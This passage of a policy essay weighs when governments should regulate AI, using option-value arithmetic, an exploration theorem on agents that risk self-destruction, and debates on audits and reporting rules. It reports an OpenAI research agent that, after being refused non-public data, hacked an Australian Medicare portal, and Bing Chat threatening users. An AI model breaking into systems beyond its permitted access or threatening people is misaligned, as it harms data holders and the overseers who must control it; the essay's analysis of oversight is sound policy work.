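These guarantees cover the worst case relative to the regulator's own best plan, so they do not make a bad plan safe. The regulator still has to estimate how likely harm is and how quickly each kind of evidence will come, and be able to enforce the cap. The result also fails if the firm is more cautious than society, since a cap cannot make anyone go faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them. They add that a slower pace can allow time to reduce the harms as well as to learn about them, which is the purpose of the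 early safety research in Gan's model.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. More powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. This outcome is some evidence about the risk, but it doesn't show that a pause would have been wrong given what people knew in 2023, since even a gamble with a 15% chance of disaster turns out well 85% of the time.

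### When one trial can end the game

In the slot-machine example near the beginning, the player did better by trying the unknown machine, which pays either 30 or 80 cents, before settling for the one that always pays 60. The player could always go back. Suppose instead that the first pull of the unknown machine might end the game before it pays anything. With two plays left, the player should try it only if the chance of this is below 4%. With ten plays left, the limit is about 12%. The limit never goes above one in seven, no matter how long the game is, because a player with more plays left also has more to lose.

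Much of the theory of learning by trial and error avoids this problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that a learner can get from any situation to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that meet a standard that sounds modest. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent must eventually do as well as it still can, even if its earlier mistakes have permanently limited what it can achieve.

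They prove that even this standard is dangerous. Their "No Heaven" condition assumes that the agent's real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever. Under that condition, with probability 1, the agent either is destroyed or loses any real opportunity to destroy itself. They regard the second outcome as incapacitation for a capable agent in the real world, since people and autopilots ordinarily have many ways to destroy themselves.

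To see why, suppose the agent tries an action a few times and then gives it up for good. In some other possible environment, everything the agent has seen so far would be the same, but one more try would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can never give up on any action, including those that might destroy it. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

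The theorem applies to agents that must do well in every computable environment and have unlimited time, a much stronger requirement than any government faces. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can decide to stop exploring. In an example from the paper, a familiar action always pays 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a 50% chance of never paying and otherwise pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the unfamiliar action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, more than the familiar action's 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never pay. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop, even though it will never know for certain.

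Cohen and colleagues also design an agent, called Mentee, that lets a mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from them. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, but it is only as safe as the mentor's choices. Pilots and surgeons could mentor agents in their own fields, but nobody has comparable experience of deploying an AI more capable than any before it. Gans's case for faster adoption is therefore much stronger for harms that people can survive and correct, such as fraud, than for harms that would leave nobody able to respond.

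### Would the same reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

In February 2024, Matthew Barnett, a critic of heavy AI regulation, objected to the argument that delaying AI preserves option value because AI will change the world so much. He wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts on an effective altruist forum, that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution and many other kinds of social and moral change.

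Another user, emre kaplan, replied that AI will probably change the world irreversibly and that people are still learning from studying it. In kaplan's view, a 2% better chance of "utopia" rather than "mediocrity" would matter far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett answered that all actions are irreversible in a sense, so the argument seemed to amount to a general rule to delay large changes.

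A third user, Michael_PJ, doubted that people could have used whatever they learned by delaying the industrial revolution. He thought that if they could have, delay might have been right, and the good outcome doesn't prove that caution would have been a mistake. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states that, in general, delay can beat acting now only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action to become more beneficial.

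Barnett's objection is a good argument against delaying every large change, but the calculation doesn't imply that rule. In the version of Gans's example with a laboratory and irreversible deployment, waiting is better than immediate full use only if the study has at least a 46% chance of detecting a harm that exists. If Michael_PJ is right, a study before the industrial revolution would have had almost no chance of doing so, and the same calculation would have favoured going ahead. Anyone who wants to delay AI on these grounds should say what people would study in the meantime and how likely they are to find a serious problem.

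They also need to count the benefits lost during a delay. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett argues for faster AI largely because it could help people alive today, including through quicker medical progress. Some of those people would die during a long delay. If early use in the example were worth 0.5 per unit instead of 0.25, with everything in the second period unchanged, waiting would make sense only if the study had at least a 93% chance of finding the harm.

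## Judging whether to wait before regulating

A government that waits a year to regulate AI can still act then and may know more, while a law it passes now may be hard to repeal. In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses this difference to argue for a wait-and-see policy of holding back new regulation until evidence shows which harms are real.

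Rinehart thinks governments should often wait before regulating AI, although many people worry that AI is moving faster than government and conclude that governments should hurry. Rinehart borrows the concept of a real option from finance, where it means the right but not the obligation to invest. A firm that could build a factory holds a real option because it can invest now or decide later. A regulator holds a similar option and uses it up by passing a rule, so the rule's benefits should exceed its costs by at least the value of the option.

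Waiting is most valuable when an early rule is likely to target the wrong harm or the wrong companies. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give two American examples. Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

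Existing law also continues to apply while a government waits. Rinehart counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI. He also points to court cases on algorithmic discrimination and official powers to protect consumers and recall products. He adds that large companies often ask for new laws because clear rules reduce their legal risk, but that a hurried law could still leave the public worse off.

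The US government has considered making this kind of reasoning part of agencies' cost-benefit analysis. In April 2023, the White House budget office published a draft of Circular A-4, its guide to that analysis, which said that agencies might find it useful to treat a rule as an option in some situations, such as when they regulate an endangered species. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, argues for much wider use on the grounds that nearly every rule is hard to reverse. The Center accepts that the calculation will sometimes favour acting at once.

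### How long a regulator can afford to wait

Suppose an AI product has a 50% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and a permanent rule would prevent all of it at a cost of 40 units. Passing the rule now is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 units more than never regulating.

A regulator who waits a year and then learns for certain whether the harm is real can skip the rule, and save the 40, in the half of cases where the product is harmless. In the other half, some of the harm may have become impossible to prevent. If k is the share lost in this way, waiting is worth

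0.5 × [100(1 − k) − 40] = 30 − 50k

Waiting is therefore better than acting now if k is below 0.4.

However, the evidence may not come, or the government may not act on it. With k at 0.2, waiting is worth 20 if the evidence is certain to come and the government is certain to act on it. If the regulator has learned nothing after a year, passing the rule then gains nothing, because it would prevent an expected 40 of harm at a cost of 40. So the value of waiting is 20 multiplied by the chance that evidence arrives and the government acts on it. Waiting beats acting now only if that chance is above 50%.

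Now suppose the evidence is certain to arrive and the regulator can repeal the rule after a year, which limits the rule's total cost to 5 if the product turns out to be harmless. Acting now is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 5 = 27.5 and beats waiting if k is above 0.05.

| Share of harm lost by waiting (k) | Wait for certain evidence | Act now, permanent rule | Act now, repealable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
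| 0 | 30 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 27.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 27.5 |

With even odds and certain evidence, the regulator should act now if the harm that can no longer be prevented after a year's wait, 100k, exceeds the total cost of a needless rule.

### Rules and deployments can both be hard to undo

People who argue for waiting tend to count only the cost of a rule that a government cannot revoke, while people who argue for acting tend to count only irreversible harm. Rinehart does not estimate how much harm a delay would make impossible to prevent. The CGO wants regulators to ask how easily they could revoke a rule, but its list of questions does not include how easily anyone could undo the harm. The draft circular did warn that postponing a rule may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm.

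Rinehart replies to people who fear existential risk that "detection is more important than prevention". That can be right only if a government has enough time to act between the detection of the danger and the harm. In the example, he needs k to be small.

The case for acting now, on the other hand, depends on repeal being likely. Acting now is worth 10 + 17.5p, where p is the chance that the government repeals a needless rule. With k at 0.2, this beats waiting only if p is above 57%. The CGO cites an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated since they were first passed. The remaining third is a poor guide to p, since many old rules have stayed the same because nobody wanted to change them, and an update is not a repeal. If p were that low, though, acting now would be worth 15.7, compared with 20 for waiting. An expiry date may not help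 as much as its supporters hope. Congress wrote the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005 and then extended it several times.

If a government can in practice repeal its rules, uncertainty about their effects is a reason to try them. The legal scholar Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, whom the CGO quotes, argues that when two reversible policies have similar expected benefits, the regulator should choose the one with the more variable outcome, because it can keep the policy if it works and repeal it if it doesn't. Askell's doctor had a similar reason to try the uncertain Drug C.

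Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, describe AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They use the same theory as Rinehart but think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harms are so large.

A ban on regulation can also be hard to undo. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or to put federal rules in its place. Anyone who opposes early state laws because they are hard to repeal has the same reason to oppose an early ban on them.

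### Whether the evidence reaches the regulator

A wait-and-see policy works only if the regulator sees the evidence. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

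OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, 29 days later, the company emailed the agency in charge of Medicare at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, 92 days after the breach happened.

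Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay. OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

A supporter of waiting could fairly call this case a success. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, and the government eventually found out, set up a taskforce, and now has a stronger case for AI safety legislation in 2027. But the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and the breach happened during training and evaluation. A regulator who watched only products on the market would not have known about it until OpenAI sent its email. A legal duty to report incidents promptly could have shortened the 29 days, but not the time OpenAI took to find the breach or the nine days it took to pass the news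 on within government.

In other cases the regulator may learn a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used private data that Anthropic provided on how much AI was speeding up its research. Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as development at about twice the pace of a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

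Anthropic said that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to redact them, since information about a rival can make a race more dangerous, as the racing models near the beginning showed. But outsiders then have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring companies to report such evidence to it confidentially.

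A regulator that seldom hears about incidents learns little from a year without reports. Suppose a harmful product has a 30% chance of causing an incident that the regulator hears about within a year, and a harmless product never does. After a year without reports, the regulator in the example should lower its estimate of danger only from 50% to 41%. With k at 0.2, waiting is worth 6, less than the 10 from acting now. If a reporting rule raised the 30% chance to 80%, waiting would be worth 16. The rule is therefore worth up to 6 to the regulator, and anyone who prefers waiting has a good reason to support it.

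### Rules that produce evidence

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the regulator's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly, so acting early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They recommend no particular policy, but they report that AI companies have already acted without conclusive data. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

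In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

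They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States had only one fully in place, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies. The 2023 draft of *Circular A-4* similarly suggested that agencies short of data might collect it as part of a regulation. Researchers who want more evidence would also welcome such rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by leading developers.

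Casper and colleagues doubt that enough evidence will appear without such rules. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that follows this advice may have little evidence to give a regulator who later asks for it.

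They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation by stressing doubt. The comparison is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't establish that AI is dangerous. Too much regulation can also do serious harm. Winter and Bullock think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

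Critics say process rules burden developers and could lead to heavier regulation. The burden depends on the rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which was later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Audits cost more, and a duty to publish can expose trade secrets. Winter and Bullock therefore want companies to send sensitive information to a government office and publish only the rest.

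Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about heavier regulation by arguing that new rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers that they were needed. A supporter of wait-and-see can hardly object, because waiting has value only if evidence can lead to a rule. A better objection is that more information does not always produce better decisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US policy, discusses the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. Good's theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes that the decision-maker interprets the evidence correctly.

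That requires skilled staff. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the capacity to regulate well, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Suppose the regulator in the example gets its evidence after one year but needs another year to hire people, and k rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 10 instead of 20, no more than acting now. A government can also decide its response in advance through an if-then rule, which takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model failing a particular test.

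Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on this preparation, and that even a 95% chance of wasting it is acceptable when the stakes are as high as another industrial revolution. GiveWell worried about this kind of reasoning because large enough stakes can seem to justify any expense. A programme still has to improve some later decision by more than other uses of the same money would.

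They also take seriously the objection that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or that a government will abuse them, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals and rely on elected officials to oversee the agencies. Their plan is easier to defend when it requires testing and reporting, which give a government little power over anyone, than when it lets a government stop a company's work.

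### Outside auditors and a 60 to 90 day wait

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, September 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a company's safety policy is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. Until the standards exist, auditors will have to decide for themselves what is adequate.

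The audits will help a government decide when to regulate only if the government sees all the results, including those a company would rather redact. If the commitment to audits is voluntary, a company can also withdraw from it, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to withdraw.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but he called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the regulation example, testing would raise the chance that evidence arrives, and the power to block training would raise the chance that the government acts on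 it. The wait would lower k by giving people time to find a problem before developers build on the model.

The right length for such a wait depends on how likely danger is and how good the tests are. In the release example near the beginning, the developer that put the chance of danger at 2% would break even on a test of about two and a half months, which is in the middle of Amodei's range. The developer that put it at 10% could justify a longer wait. Amodei's wait would delay research rather than sales, so it would have different downsides, including any advantage lost to rivals who did not wait.

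The Medicare case suggests that time alone may not be enough. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, so a 60-day wait could have ended before anyone outside the company knew about the breach. Evaluators inside the lab might have learned of it sooner, but they would have had to find it among billions of runs.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Large companies can indeed bear the fixed costs of audits and tests more easily than small ones, and Rinehart's point about why companies ask for laws applies here too. Exempting small developers would reduce this advantage, but the law would need to let an agency update the exemption, which could otherwise go out of date as quickly as the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. Winter and Bullock also argue that research in authoritarian states would almost certainly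 continue, so restricting developers in democracies might not lower the long-run risk.
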